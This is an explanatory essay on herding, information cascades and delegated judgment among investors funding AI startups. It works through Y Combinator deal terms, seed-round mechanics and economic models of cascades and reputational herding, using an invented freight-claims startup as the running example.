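# Herding and Delegated Judgment in the Funding of AI Startups

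## How AI startups raise their first money and who vouches for them

Investors herd when they make similar choices because they respond to one another's choices, and not only because they see the same facts. Herding often goes together with delegated judgment, which means relying on another party's verdict instead of one's own assessment. Economists have studied both for decades, in areas such as share trading and bank lending. Startup funding is a natural place to look for them too, because an investor in a two-person company has very little to examine and can easily find out who else has invested. Today this mostly concerns AI startups. About 90% of the companies in the spring 2025 batch of Y Combinator (YC), the best-known startup programme, worked on AI, according to TBPN Digest's *Garry Tan on YC's first Spring batch* (2025), a summary of an interview with Tan, who runs YC.

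AI startups raise money in stages. Many start at an accelerator such as YC, which takes startups by application for a fixed-length programme, gives them money and advice, and presents them to investors. The next stage is the seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares, or of rights to future shares, to outside investors. The Series A usually follows a year or more later and is typically the first round in which a professional fund buys a large block of shares at a fixed price. At every stage after the first, new investors can see who has already invested.

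### How a venture fund earns its money

Most of the larger sums come from venture funds. A fund's managers raise the money from limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families. The limited partners commit a sum for about ten years but do not pick the companies. The managers invest the money in the first few years and return the proceeds when a company goes public or a bigger company buys it. By convention, the managers take a yearly fee of around 2% of the fund and about 20% of the profit.

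A few successes decide a fund's result, as a hypothetical $100 million fund shows. Fees use up $20 million over ten years, and the remaining $80 million buys 10% stakes in twenty companies at $4 million each. As the companies sell more shares to later investors, each stake shrinks to 5%. If the limited partners hope to triple their money, the fund must collect $350 million, because the managers keep a fifth of the $250 million profit. If ten companies sell for a respectable $100 million each and the rest return nothing, the fund collects $50 million, half of what its backers put in. If one company sells for $7 billion and the other nineteen fail, the fund collects the full $350 million.

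For a manager in this position, missing the one good investment is worse than making many bad ones. The real odds of finding a good one are low. Y Combinator's *Press* page reports over 5,000 startups funded since 2005, more than 100 of them worth over $1 billion. That is roughly one in fifty, though many of the 5,000 are still too young to have had the chance. YC also invests partly on other people's behalf. According to Y Combinator's *The New Deal*, by 2014 part of each investment came from a fund with limited partners, although YC itself had none.

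### From application to Series A

At Cormorant, an invented startup, two engineers are building an AI agent that handles claims for damaged freight. The accelerator's rules and prices below are real.

Cormorant applies to Y Combinator (YC) online, and its founders don't need anyone to introduce them. Many investors rely on introductions, according to YC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For the Summer 2026 batch, YC set a deadline of May 4 and promised decisions by June 5. YC interviews promising applicants, usually by video, and typically decides the same day.

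Y Combinator accepts few applicants, and its acceptance rate has fallen. In 2022 it funded 414 of 17,000 applicants in winter (2.4%) and 240 of 19,000 in summer (1.3%). By June 2025 the rate was 0.8%, which TBPN Digest attributes to the limited time of YC's 15 partners rather than a shortage of good applicants. *YC's Record Breaking W26 Demo Day Recap*, in the newsletter lobstercap from Lobster Capital, a fund that backs YC companies, reports 23,000 applications for Winter 2026, with under 1% accepted. A founder's chances of eventually getting in are somewhat better than these rates suggest, because about half the companies in a typical batch had applied more than once.

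Y Combinator's (YC's) batches have grown. In *I read all 236 companies in YC Summer 2026*, Hamamoto (2026) used YC's public directory to count 621 companies across the four batches of 2025, then 199 in Winter 2026, 196 in Spring and 236 in Summer. The three 2026 batches total 631 companies, more than all four 2025 batches combined.

Cormorant gets in, and YC invests at once. Nathoo, in *The Y Combinator Deal*, sets out the standard terms: $500,000 in two parts, both on a contract that YC devised and calls a safe (simple agreement for future equity). A safe gives the investor no shares today. It turns into shares when the company first sells stock at a fixed price. Its main term is usually a valuation cap, the highest company value at which the investor's money converts. The two parts of YC's deal work like this:

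- $125,000 buys a fixed 7% of the company.
- $375,000 goes in on an uncapped safe with a "most favored nation" clause. It has no price of its own and takes over the best terms that Cormorant gives any other safe investor before the first priced round.

If Cormorant then sells safes at a $15 million cap, as in Nathoo's example, the second part becomes $375,000 / $15,000,000 = 2.5%, and YC holds 9.5% in total. At a $40 million cap, the second part falls to 0.94% and the total to 7.94%. The higher the cap other investors accept, the smaller the share founders give up for YC's second cheque. YC's price is in line with the market. Walker (2025), in *The YC Deal Is Right in Line With Market SAFE Terms*, found in data from Carta, whose software tracks startup ownership, that the median startup raising $500,000 in 2025 also sold 7%. Walker's comparison leaves out the extra percent or two from the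 second safe.

For three months the founders meet weekly with one YC partner, and towards the end YC introduces them to investors before Demo Day. Y Combinator's *Demo Day FAQ* describes an invite-only audience of about 1,000 investors and media, with software generating the invitations based on each investor's recent investments in YC startups. Most of the audience has therefore already backed at least one startup that YC chose. Y Combinator's *2026 Demo Day Dates* (2025) lists September 10 for the Summer 2026 batch and December 2 for the Fall batch, the latest date given.

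Y Combinator (YC)'s Demo Day moves quickly. In *Decoding YC's S25 Demo Day*, Oak (2025), an investor who writes for the firm Alumni Ventures, reports that 144 startups pitched for one minute each over six hours at the spring 2025 event, which drew more than 1,500 investors. Many teams had written offers from top firms before the pitches began. Attendees mark the startups they want to meet in an online system as they watch, and YC's *Demo Day Tips* tell them to expect a standard protocol for handshake deals and the same safe paperwork from nearly everyone. Caldwell (2023), writing from inside YC in *Why investors (secretly) love YC*, acknowledged that investors complain about "too high" valuations and "too fast" deals, but answered that almost all of YC's top companies by revenue raised their first rounds from investors who saw them at Demo Day.

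According to the newsletter lobstercap, the default round after Demo Day in March 2026 was $4 million at a $40 million post-money valuation (a company value that includes the money raised), up from $2 million at $20 million three years earlier. It also reports that about ten companies in the Winter 2026 batch raised at $100 million. The newsletter defends these prices on the ground that AI tools let companies grow faster, and reports that 14 companies in the batch had reached $1 million in annualized revenue, three times as many as in the previous batch. Lobster Capital buys into new batches and holds stakes from old ones, so high prices make its new investments more expensive but raise the value of its existing ones. The doubling could reflect faster growth or investors bidding because others are bidding, and the price alone is not enough to tell which.

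Cormorant takes the default terms. A seed fund offers $2.5 million and becomes the lead investor, who sets the terms of the round and whom the others expect to examine the company most closely. A dozen small funds and angels (individuals investing their own money) fill the remaining $1.5 million. They sign the same documents and can treat the lead's presence as proof that somebody has done due diligence, the checks an investor makes before investing. This is known as proxy due diligence. Safes also let a company raise money without a lead. Y Combinator's *SAFE User Guide* mentions a company that raises $500,000 from ten angels at $50,000 each. In a round like that, no particular investor is responsible for examining the company closely.

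Eighteen months later a larger fund offers $15 million in a Series A for 20% of Cormorant. The safes convert into shares, giving YC 7.94%, the seed investors 10% and the founders about 82%. The new fund's 20%, plus a further 5% of the enlarged total set aside for employees' stock options, then cuts each of those stakes by a quarter, to roughly 6%, 7.5% and 61.5%. The seed investors' $4 million is now worth $5.6 million on paper. YC also has the right to buy more shares in the round to maintain its percentage, and the new fund can see whether it does.

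### Why there is so little to go on

Seed investors decide when there is the least evidence about Cormorant. YC says that on average 40% of the companies it funds are just an idea and that most have no revenue, though 7% of recent batches had more than $50,000 in monthly revenue when they got in. By Hamamoto's count, the median team in Summer 2026 had two people. There are no accounts worth auditing, and the founders may change the product before the end of the year.

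By Demo Day, most startups have about three months of results. Weekly revenue growth across the Winter 2026 batch averaged 14%, which multiplies revenue by about 4.8 over twelve weeks. A startup that grows from $2,000 a month to $9,600 matches that average, and one new customer could account for the whole rise. A few companies are much easier to judge because they have substantial revenue, including one in that batch with $27 million annualized.

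AI probably makes it harder to judge the rest. A working prototype used to show that a team could build. If AI tools now compress six months of engineering into six weeks, as lobstercap says, many more teams can produce one, so it is weaker evidence of a strong team. Much of what impresses in a demo may also come from a model that the startup rents from a large lab and that its competitors can rent too.

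Each investor still has some private signal, something they know or believe about a company that others cannot see. A former freight manager might know that insurers will never accept Cormorant's claims format. But private signals at this stage are weak, and visible verdicts by selective bodies are strong by comparison, or look it. Those verdicts are gatekeeper signals, and several kinds are in use:

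- Admission to an accelerator. At YC the decision rests on a written application and an interview, before any of the progress that investors see on Demo Day.
- The name of the lead investor, or of any well-known fund or founder who has already invested.
- An earlier investor's decision to buy more in the next round. Such investors have watched the company from close by, so when one of them declines, newcomers notice.
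- A founder's past selection by someone else, such as a top AI lab that hired them. The Winter 2026 batch had 24 repeat founders, and 15 of them had already been through YC.
- A named customer, or a letter of intent from one. A company in the same batch had $175 million in such letters, which usually do not bind the customer to buy.

Investors also look at the price of the round and how fast it fills, neither of which is decided by a single body. Some calculate their own scores. Rebel Fund, which has attended every YC Demo Day since 2013, built a machine-learning algorithm to rate the companies in each batch. According to The VC Corner's *YC W26 Demo Day* (2026), the algorithm put 35% of the Winter 2026 companies in the top fifth of all the YC companies it had ever rated.

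These signals overlap. Cormorant's lead may have come to Demo Day because it trusts YC, the angels invested because of the lead, and the round then filled quickly. An investor who counts admission, a good lead and a full round as three points in Cormorant's favor may be counting YC's same-day decision three times.

### Herding and what only looks like it

If forty funds ask to meet Cormorant on the same afternoon, they are herding if each asks because it has heard that other funds want in. The same rush can have other causes. All forty may have seen the same revenue chart and liked it without needing to know what the others thought, which is a response to shared public information. A new AI model may have made claims-handling agents reliable for the first time that spring, so funds in San Francisco and Seoul went looking for one in the same month. Economists would call this a technology shock.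 Or the lead investor may have offered slices of the round to funds it often works with, which is deliberate co-investment.

In all of these cases, an outsider sees forty funds interested in one company, but the cases differ in how strongly the fortieth fund's interest counts as evidence. If the funds read the chart separately, forty readers have agreed, and each had a chance to catch a mistake in judging it. But if thirty-eight are interested because of the other two, the forty together know about as much as two funds do.

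The lines between independent judgment, delegated judgment and herding are not sharp. A co-investor may check the company independently, but one who leaves that to the lead investor has delegated judgment by private arrangement without following a crowd. Admission to YC is also hard to classify because it is both public information and an investor's choice, since YC buys a stake. An investor who responds to it is therefore responding to another investor. That can be sensible when YC knows more, and a single fund that trusts YC has delegated its judgment whether or not other funds do the same.

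Some kinds of evidence separate the explanations better than others. In a laboratory game, the experimenter gives each player a private signal and so knows exactly when a player ignores it to follow others. In a field experiment, researchers can send real investors the same pitch and add a famous backer's name to some copies at random. A regression discontinuity design compares applicants who just made an accelerator's cutoff with those who just missed it. The two groups should be nearly alike in quality, so a gap in later funding suggests an effect of admission itself rather than a selection effect, the part of a group's success that comes from who was chosen.

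Investment records show the order in which funds invested. If funds are herding, they should invest after others' choices become visible, whereas a new technology should also attract funds that cannot see one another's choices. Co-investors should appear together in round after round. But if investors all acted on a fact that nobody wrote down, they will look in the records as if they followed one another. Surveys and the histories of failed companies can show whether anyone did the checks that others assumed had been done. Funding totals and counts of similar products are the easiest evidence to get, but they measure only the degree of clustering, which any of the four explanations would produce.

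## Information cascades: how following others can make a whole market wrong

An information cascade is a run of decisions in which each person follows the earlier ones regardless of their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) set out the theory independently. In both, people follow others only because the others might know something, whereas real investors also protect their reputations and share costs. A crowd of sensible people can make the wrong choice this way even when they know enough between them to make the right one.

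### Three investors in a line

Suppose Cormorant, the invented freight-claims startup, is equally likely to be a good company whose shares will be worth $1 each or a bad one whose shares will be worth nothing. A share costs 50 cents. Investors consider the company one at a time, starting with Amara, Boris, Clara and Dmitri, followed by many others. Each researches Cormorant and gets a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time, then buys or declines. Later investors see that decision but not the signal behind it. An investor who sees the odds as even tosses a coin.

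Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine the evidence, and it is simplest to apply using odds. The odds that Cormorant is good start at 1 to 1. A good signal appears 70% of the time at a good company and 30% of the time at a bad one, so it multiplies the odds by 7/3. A bad signal multiplies them by 3/7. At 50 cents a share, an investor should buy when the odds are better than even.

Amara has only her own signal. She buys if it is good and declines if it is bad, so her decision reveals her signal. Suppose she buys. If Boris's signal is also good, he buys. If it is bad, the two signals cancel, the odds return to 1 to 1, and he tosses his coin.

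Suppose Boris also buys. Clara knows that Amara's signal was good. Boris's probably was too, but he may have had a bad signal and bought on a coin flip. At a good company, Amara and Boris both buy with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595. At a bad company, the probability is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195. Before Clara considers her own signal, the odds that Cormorant is good are therefore 0.595 to 0.195, or about 3 to 1. If her signal is bad, she multiplies by 3/7 and gets 1.3 to 1, a 57% chance that Cormorant is good, so she buys anyway.

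Clara would also have bought on a good signal, so her decision doesn't reveal what she found. Dmitri understands this, so he faces the same 3 to 1 odds that she did and buys whatever his signal. The thousandth investor does the same and is still only 75% sure.

Two refusals at the start produce the mirror image, in which everyone declines. If Amara and Boris choose differently, their signals must have been opposite, so they cancel and Clara starts afresh as if she were first. At a good company, then, the first two decisions set off the right cascade 59.5% of the time and the wrong one 19.5% of the time. The remaining 21% of the time the process starts again. The right cascade therefore wins in 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 75% of cases and the wrong one in 25%. For signals that are right with probability p, Bikhchandani and colleagues give the general formula:

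chance of the right cascade = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

If 21 investors looked at Cormorant separately, voted in secret and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 3% of the time. Investors who act one after another in a line of 21 have just as many signals, but on average only about two and a half of them act before the cascade starts. Watching one another therefore cuts the error rate only from 30%, which is Amara's rate on her own, to 25%. With weaker signals, right 60% of the time, the error rate falls from 40% to 37%, while 21 secret votes would bring it down to 17%.

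The order of the signals also matters. Two good signals followed by two bad ones lead everyone to buy, and the same four in reverse order lead everyone to decline. In both cases, Clara does best by following, but the people behind her lose out because they learn nothing from her choice. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction.

The argument doesn't depend on even odds and a 50-cent share, which only keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose that only one company in fifty is a winner, and that a share costs a fiftieth of what a winner's share will be worth. The investors reason exactly as before. Out of 1,000 companies, investors in cascades fund 15 of the 20 winners and 242 of the 980 others. Only 6% of the funded companies are winners, but that is about three times the 2% that investors need to break even. So investors can make money overall even when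 cascades lead them to fund hundreds of bad companies and miss a quarter of the good ones.

Banerjee's model suits an investor choosing among many companies. One option in a continuous range is right, and only that exact option pays. Each person has either no information or a tip that may be correct or pure noise. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of thirty years of this work, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain that people copy a predecessor's pick because it has some chance of being exactly right, while a pick close to it has almost none. Compromising between one's own tip and someone else's choice is therefore not sensible. An investor who expects one company to win the whole market for freight-claims agents is in much the same position.

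### When an accelerator decides first

Suppose an accelerator announces its verdict on Cormorant before Amara looks, and its verdicts are right 80% of the time, an illustrative figure. A favorable verdict puts the odds that Cormorant is good at 4 to 1. If Amara's own signal is bad, the odds fall to 4 × 3/7 = 1.7 to 1, or a 63% chance that Cormorant is good, so she still buys. Everyone after her does the same. If the verdict is unfavorable, nobody buys, even if their own signals are good.

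Because every investor follows the accelerator instead of their own judgment, the market is now right exactly as often as the accelerator, 80% of the time. That beats the 75% of an ordinary cascade, but the hundredth investor's decision is no better informed than the first's. A majority vote among three investors who judged separately would be right 78% of the time, about as often as the accelerator, and a vote among five would be right 84%.

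The accelerator needs only a slight edge in accuracy to start a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that, for this kind of signal, if the most accurate person decides first, everyone else follows. An accelerator that was right 72% of the time would start a cascade just as surely, and the market would then be right 72% of the time, which is worse than having no accelerator at all. According to the survey, the ancient Hebrew high court guarded against this problem by having judges vote in reverse order of seniority, so that the senior judges' votes would not sway the rest. Startups, by contrast, usually get the most prominent verdict first.

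An early verdict also removes the reason to check. Amara's research takes time, and she would make the same decision whatever it showed. Only a check more accurate than the accelerator's could change that. Suppose the lead investor's due diligence is right 85% of the time. After a favorable verdict, a bad finding lowers the odds to 0.7 to 1, and the lead declines. A good finding raises them to almost 23 to 1, and later investors can be 96% sure. A lead whose checks are right 75% of the time would invest whatever they found, which gives later investors no new information. Those investors can't tell from outside which kind of lead they are following.

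Investors need not act in a fixed order for a cascade to form. The survey describes a 1997 model by Zhang in which investors choose when to act, and only each investor knows how accurate their own signal is. They all wait at first to see what others do. The best-informed investor gains least from waiting and moves first, and everyone else follows immediately. A seed round that stays empty for weeks and fills within days of a lead's commitment fits this pattern, and the whole round then depends on one investor's signal.

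### How little it takes to break a cascade

A cascade doesn't get stronger as it gets longer. After a thousand investors, it still rests on what Amara and Boris knew, and the investors in it know that. Suppose bad news about Cormorant then becomes public, from a source that is right 57% of the time. An investor with a bad signal, who would have bought before, now puts the odds slightly below even and declines. Investors are then using their own signals again, and the next cascade may go either way. The cascade behind the 80% accelerator is sturdier, but news that is right 64% of the time would break it.

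Bikhchandani and colleagues offer a possible example from farming. In a New Mexico village of 84 growers, 60% had taken up a new hybrid corn by 1947, two years after it arrived. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, but by 1949 only 3% still grew it because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

Because cascades are fragile, the market has a chance to correct itself. In the 1992 paper's calculation, when signals are right 75% of the time, an ordinary cascade ends up right 81% of the time. If an average of one public signal of the same quality comes out per thousand decisions, the figure rises to 86%, and with ten it reaches 98%. Such public evidence comes slowly in startup investing, since the real result of a seed investment may take most of a decade to appear.

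Cascades can collapse even when the best choice hasn't changed. In one example from the survey, a long line of people make decisions in turn, and just before the 101st decides, there is a 10% chance that the best choice is redrawn. The best choice changes only 5% of the time, yet the crowd's behavior flips more than 9% of the time, because the possibility of change leads people to rely on their own signals again. Investors in AI startups face that possibility whenever a large lab releases a new model that might do what a startup's product does.

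All this depends on investors understanding that the people ahead of them were following too. Missing this is called correlation neglect, which means treating opinions as independent when they share a source. An investor who takes ten purchases in a row for ten separate good signals will calculate odds of nearly 5,000 to 1. If the purchases came from a cascade, the true odds are 3 to 1. In some models covered by the survey, such investors become almost certain of the wrong answer, and grow more certain as more people follow. Counting Cormorant's admission, lead and full round separately is a small version of this mistake. If many investors make it, a funding wave would be much harder to stop than the 1992 model implies.

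One person with an unusually precise signal can also end a cascade. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, point out that this person will act on the signal regardless of the crowd, which gives later investors new information.

### Prices that move and prices that don't

A price that rises with demand does more than anything else to prevent cascades. Say Amara buys Cormorant at 50 cents and the price moves to 70 cents, the value implied by her purchase. Boris then values a share at 50 cents if his signal is bad, so he declines, and at 84 cents if it is good, so he buys. His choice reveals his signal, the price adjusts, and Clara's choice depends on her own signal in the same way. In 1998 Avery and Zemsky proved a version of this for a stock market with competing dealers and some customers who trade for unrelated reasons. In the survey's account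 of their basic model, no cascade ever forms and the price converges on the true value.

The result weakens when investors value the same asset differently. Bikhchandani and his co-authors give privately held companies and assets with control rights as examples. In those markets, some people buy and others sell regardless of their signals, even though prices adjust.

Welch, one of the three 1992 authors, studied the opposite case in a separate model from the same year. There a company sells shares at one price to a line of buyers, as US law requires in a stock market debut. With signals that are right 70% of the time, three prices are worth considering. (Buyers who are undecided buy, in this version, and the line is long.)

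| Price per share | Chance that a buying cascade starts | Average income per share offered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | certain | 30 cents |
| 50 cents | 63% | 32 cents |
| 70 cents | 37% | 26 cents |

The 50-cent price is narrowly the best. If signals are right only 60% of the time, the safe price is 40 cents and is clearly better than the alternatives. So when buyers know little, the seller does best to set a price low enough that everyone buys regardless of their own signal. Welch used this to help explain why companies underprice their shares when they go public. A founder who gets only one attempt at a round has even more reason than Welch's seller to prefer the certain sale.

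A seed round looks more like Welch's model than like a stock market. Cormorant's dozen smaller investors all sign at the $40 million cap that the lead accepted. For the price to adjust as it does in a stock market, a cap that started at $40 million would have to rise to $56 million after one cheque and $68 million after the next. Safes are separate contracts, so a founder could raise the cap that way. But the default cap that lobstercap reported is one figure for the whole batch, and only a few companies raised far above it.

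High prices may bring back some independent judgment. Suppose the 80% accelerator's verdict is favorable and the share price rises from 50 cents to 80 cents as a result. An investor with a bad signal now values a share at 63 cents and declines, so checking is useful again. The doubling of the default Demo Day price in three years could be partly such an adjustment. It would be incomplete, because a default cap can reflect what investors learn from admission about an average company in the batch, but not what they later discover about Cormorant.

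### Strong evidence, visible reasons and hidden refusals

Cascades of the 1992 kind require signals of limited strength. The survey compares two ways of scoring a company between 0 and 1. In one, even the worst score shifts the odds that the company is good by at most a factor of 3, so no investor could overrule an accelerator whose verdict had set those odds at 4 to 1. In the other, scores near 0 or 1 are almost conclusive, and an investor with a score under 0.2 would decline despite the accelerator's verdict. Such scores occur for 36% of investors who look at a bad company and 4% of those who look at a good one, so a single refusal lowers the chance that the company is good from 80% to 31%.

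Smith and Sørensen proved in 2000 that, when later investors can see every earlier decision, the market eventually settles on the right answer if there is no limit to how strong a private signal can be. If there is a limit, it may not. The former freight manager who knows that insurers will never accept Cormorant's claims format has a very strong signal. But the market can take a very long time to settle, and Cormorant's round involves about a dozen investors over a few weeks.

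The result also assumes that signals are free. In the survey's simplest example with costs, each investor must pay a little for a 70% signal. Amara pays, but Boris doesn't, because no signal he could buy would give him a reason to depart from her decision. The same is true of everyone after him, so the market is right 70% of the time, no better than Amara alone. Due diligence always costs something, so this version is probably closest to real investing.

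If Boris slightly overrates his own judgment, he always acts on his signal instead of tossing a coin, so Clara can infer the signal from his choice. Boris's overconfidence alone raises the market's accuracy from 75% to 81%, more than the accelerator did. Stubborn investors may lose money by ignoring good evidence from others, but later investors learn from their choices.

Investors could also explain their decisions. If everyone could see every earlier signal, the crowd would end up right. Partial explanations help much less. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their survey that wrong cascades can still last forever if each person learns the signal of the one just before them, or if asking a predecessor for an opinion takes even a little money or effort. In a seed round, the news that a well-known fund has committed spreads more easily than the findings of any customer calls or code reviews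 behind that decision.

When investors can choose from many cheque sizes, the amounts reveal some of the missing detail, because an enthusiastic investor can put in more. But adding just one middle option to a yes-or-no choice can make matters worse. In one of the survey's examples, again with signals that are right 70% of the time, the penalty is much larger for being badly wrong than for being half wrong. The first person therefore picks the middle option regardless of their signal, and everyone copies it. A fund that puts the same small cheque into thirty companies after Demo Day reveals similarly little about its view of each one.

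The clearest difference between the 1992 model and a seed round is that everyone in the model sees who declined. Cormorant's founders will name the funds that have committed but have no reason to list those that passed, so other investors don't see the freight manager's refusal, the most useful decision in the round. According to the survey, Guarino, Harmgart and Huck worked out in 2011 what happens if people see only how many others have said yes and don't know their own place in line. A cascade of refusals can't start, because someone who sees no purchases can't tell whether they are first in line or fiftieth. But a cascade of purchases can start, and in a large enough crowd it always does, whether the company is good or bad.

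Investors who know roughly how long a company has been raising money can infer that others have turned it down. Herrera and Hörner showed that cascades of rejection can then form. Demo Day gives investors this information because a whole batch starts raising at about the same time. If a startup's round is only half full a month later, investors can guess that many funds have passed, and perhaps that each passed because the others had. A startup outside an accelerator can claim that it began raising last week. The shared starting date helps popular companies in a batch and hurts those that begin slowly, including good ones that happened to meet two uninterested investors first.

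### All-or-nothing rounds

The basic model assumes that one investor's return doesn't depend on what the others do. This is false for startups, since one angel's $50,000 won't pay two engineers for long. If investors gain directly when others join them, cascades start sooner. Boris, who has a bad signal, now follows Amara instead of tossing a coin.

A funding threshold uses the same dependence on others' decisions to prevent cascades of refusal. Under an all-or-nothing rule, common on crowdfunding sites, nobody pays unless total support reaches a set target. *Information Cascades and Threshold Implementation* (Cong and Xiao, 2023) added this rule to the 1992 model and found that cascades of refusal do not occur before the target is met.

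Suppose Amara and Boris have both declined. In the ordinary model, Clara declines too, even with a good signal, because the odds that the company is good are still only 0.76 to 1. But if the round closes only if 11 of 21 investors sign, she signs on a good signal. She keeps her money if too few join her, and investors with bad signals won't sign until the record has turned favorable, because signing earlier would look like good news and might mislead later investors into funding a bad company. Clara therefore pays only if enough good signals follow hers to outweigh the two refusals. Once the record is strong enough, everyone signs whatever their signal, so cascades of support can still happen.

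Cong and Xiao say that early supporters in effect delegate their decision to a "gate-keeper", the investor whose signature completes the funding target. Relying on someone else's judgment works much better when that person has seen more, and this investor decides late, after watching everyone else, whereas an accelerator acting as gatekeeper decides before the evidence comes in.

The founder in this model sets both the price and the target, and no longer needs Welch's low price to avoid a collapse. As the crowd grows, the errors shrink, and in the limit good projects always get funded and bad ones never do. Some evidence from real campaigns supports the model. In *On the Role of Provision Points in Online Crowdfunding*, Burtch, Hong and Liu (2017) found that such targets considerably weaken the link between the money a campaign has already raised and the chance that a new visitor contributes.

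Only some startup rounds use thresholds. Cong and Xiao note that investors approached late in an angel round or a Series A often learn who else is investing and offer money on condition that the round reaches a certain size. A safe has no such condition unless someone adds one. If Cormorant raises $500,000 from ten angels on safes, it can spend the first angel's $50,000 as soon as the money arrives, even if the other nine never sign. Ten investors are also far fewer than the very large crowds for which the model predicts that every decision will be right.

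## Other reasons investors follow: reputation, shared costs and a common judge

In an information cascade, people copy others because those others might know something. But an investor can also have good reasons to copy people who have no special knowledge. A fund manager may do it to protect their reputation, and an angel may do it because a startup with famous backers will raise its next round more easily. Investors can also end up with the same companies without watching one another, if they all take advice from the same source.

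### Being wrong in company

Venture managers invest other people's money, and those people can't easily tell whether a manager is good. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that this uncertainty is enough to make a sensible manager copy a rival and ignore real information.

Suppose Amara and Boris, who invested for themselves in the earlier example, now manage money for others. Half of all managers are skilled and judge a company correctly 90% of the time. The rest do no better than a coin toss, so the average is 70%, as before. Nobody knows who is skilled, not even the managers. Two skilled managers always reach the same view because they rely on the same evidence, so they are either both right or both wrong. Unskilled managers guess independently.

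Amara has a good signal about Cormorant and invests. Boris has a bad one. The two cancel, so he thinks Cormorant has an even chance. His employers will judge him by his decision and by what happens to the company. If they assume that he acts on his own opinion, they will estimate the chance that he is skilled as follows:

| Boris's decision | If Cormorant succeeds | If Cormorant fails | Average |
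|---|---|---|---|
| Invests with Amara | 66% | 33% | 50% |
| Declines alone | 7% | 60% | 33% |

Disagreement counts against Boris because two skilled managers never disagree, so at least one of the pair must be guessing. If both make the same mistake, they could be two good managers who had bad luck. Boris would therefore much rather be wrong alongside Amara (33%) than alone (7%).

His employers may eventually realize that he copies. They then learn nothing about him from his investments, so their estimate stays at 50% whatever happens to Cormorant. That is still better than the 33% he can expect if he honestly refuses, so he keeps copying, and so does every manager after him. The whole line is right 70% of the time, the same as Amara alone, compared with 75% in an ordinary cascade.

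*Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2003) connects this result to Keynes's remark that "it is better to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". Keynes's claim is stronger than these numbers support, because succeeding alone leaves Boris at 60%, well above the 33% for failing together. He copies because he can't know in advance whether he would succeed alone.

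Boris also follows at prices that would stop an ordinary cascade. An investor who values a share at 50 cents would not normally pay 60 cents for it. Boris would, because his reputation depends on whether Cormorant succeeds, not on what he paid. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, consider it unclear how far price changes would correct this kind of herding.

Scharfstein and Stein believed that their result required skilled managers to see the same evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a reply also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this is required only in a special case, which in this example is exactly even starting odds. If Cormorant starts with a 60% chance, Boris still puts it at 60% after a good signal from Amara and a bad one of his own. He wants to look right, so he invests, even if skilled managers' signals are independent.

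The model fits startup investing less well. Ottaviani and Sørensen also found that even the first manager's choice is informative only when the odds aren't too lopsided, which with these signals means a chance of success between 30% and 70%. If one company in fifty is a winner, a manager whose employers scored every call would look best by declining everything. Limited partners care about the return on the whole fund, which they learn after most of a decade. Until then, they judge mostly by the names in the portfolio, so the embarrassing mistake in venture capital is probably missing the company that every rival owns. Some firms are open about such misses, however. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, recount that Bessemer Ventures passed on Google, Apple, Intel and eBay, and Bessemer lists its misses on its own website. A new fund with no successes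 to show might find it harder to publish its misses.

Two models predict that the most highly regarded managers are the least likely to herd, but they differ on the least regarded. In a 1995 model by Zwiebel, which Hirshleifer and Teoh describe, average managers herd, while very good and very poor ones deviate. In *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009), managers with good reputations pay for private information and those with poor reputations copy. The same paper warns that rules forcing funds to disclose their portfolios more often would make copying easier. Venture funds also make copying easier whenever they announce a deal.

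Reputation can also explain why many managers admit bad news at once. Hirshleifer and Teoh cite Rajan's 1994 study of New England banks, which delayed setting aside money for bad loans and then all set it aside together. A bank that does this alone looks badly run, but when every bank does it, people blame the economy. Venture funds face a similar choice about when to mark down their startups.

### Betting on the next round

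A startup that isn't yet profitable will need more investors later, so its value today depends partly on what they will do. Economists call this a payoff externality, because one investor's decision changes what the others earn.

Suppose a $200,000 stake in Cormorant will be worth $300,000 on average if the company raises a Series A and nothing if it doesn't. The stake is worth buying only if the chance of a Series A is above two-thirds. Then a famous fund joins the round, and the chance rises from 50% to 80%, because the fund has money to invest again and other investors take its calls. The expected value of the stake rises from $150,000 to $240,000. An angel should now follow the fund, even if the fund chose Cormorant at random.

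Expectations like these can be self-fulfilling. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, modeled a startup that may need several rounds of funding and goes bankrupt if it can't raise one it needs. Money is never scarce in their model. Each round's investors use a public signal of market sentiment to guess whether others will fund the next round. If they expect that no one will, they don't invest either, even though nothing about the company has changed.

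Investors can protect a company from a drought by giving it more money at the start, but they then lose the chance to stop when early results are bad. This hurts novel companies most, as a pair of invented startups shows. Each needs $2 million now and $2 million later. The steady one has a 90% chance of passing its first test and would then be worth $5.3 million. The novel one has only a 10% chance but would be worth $32 million. Investors' average profit depends on how they pay:

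| How investors pay | Steady company | Novel company |
|---|---|---|
| In two stages, next round certain | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| In two stages, 40% chance of no next round | −$0.2 million | −$0.2 million |
| All at the start | $0.8 million | −$0.8 million |

When investors fear that later funding will be scarce, they can still back the steady company by giving it all the money upfront, but nothing makes the novel company worth backing. When money is plentiful and the next round looks safe, both are worth backing.

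In a 2013 study, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested this idea on 12,285 American startups that raised their first early-stage round between 1985 and 2004, and followed them to the end of 2010. Startups first funded in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public had higher valuations. The hot-market startups also filed more patents, which other inventors cited more often. Hot-market investors therefore seem to have been backing riskier companies, not just worse ones. If they had only become careless and backed worse companies, the startups that succeeded should have done less well too.

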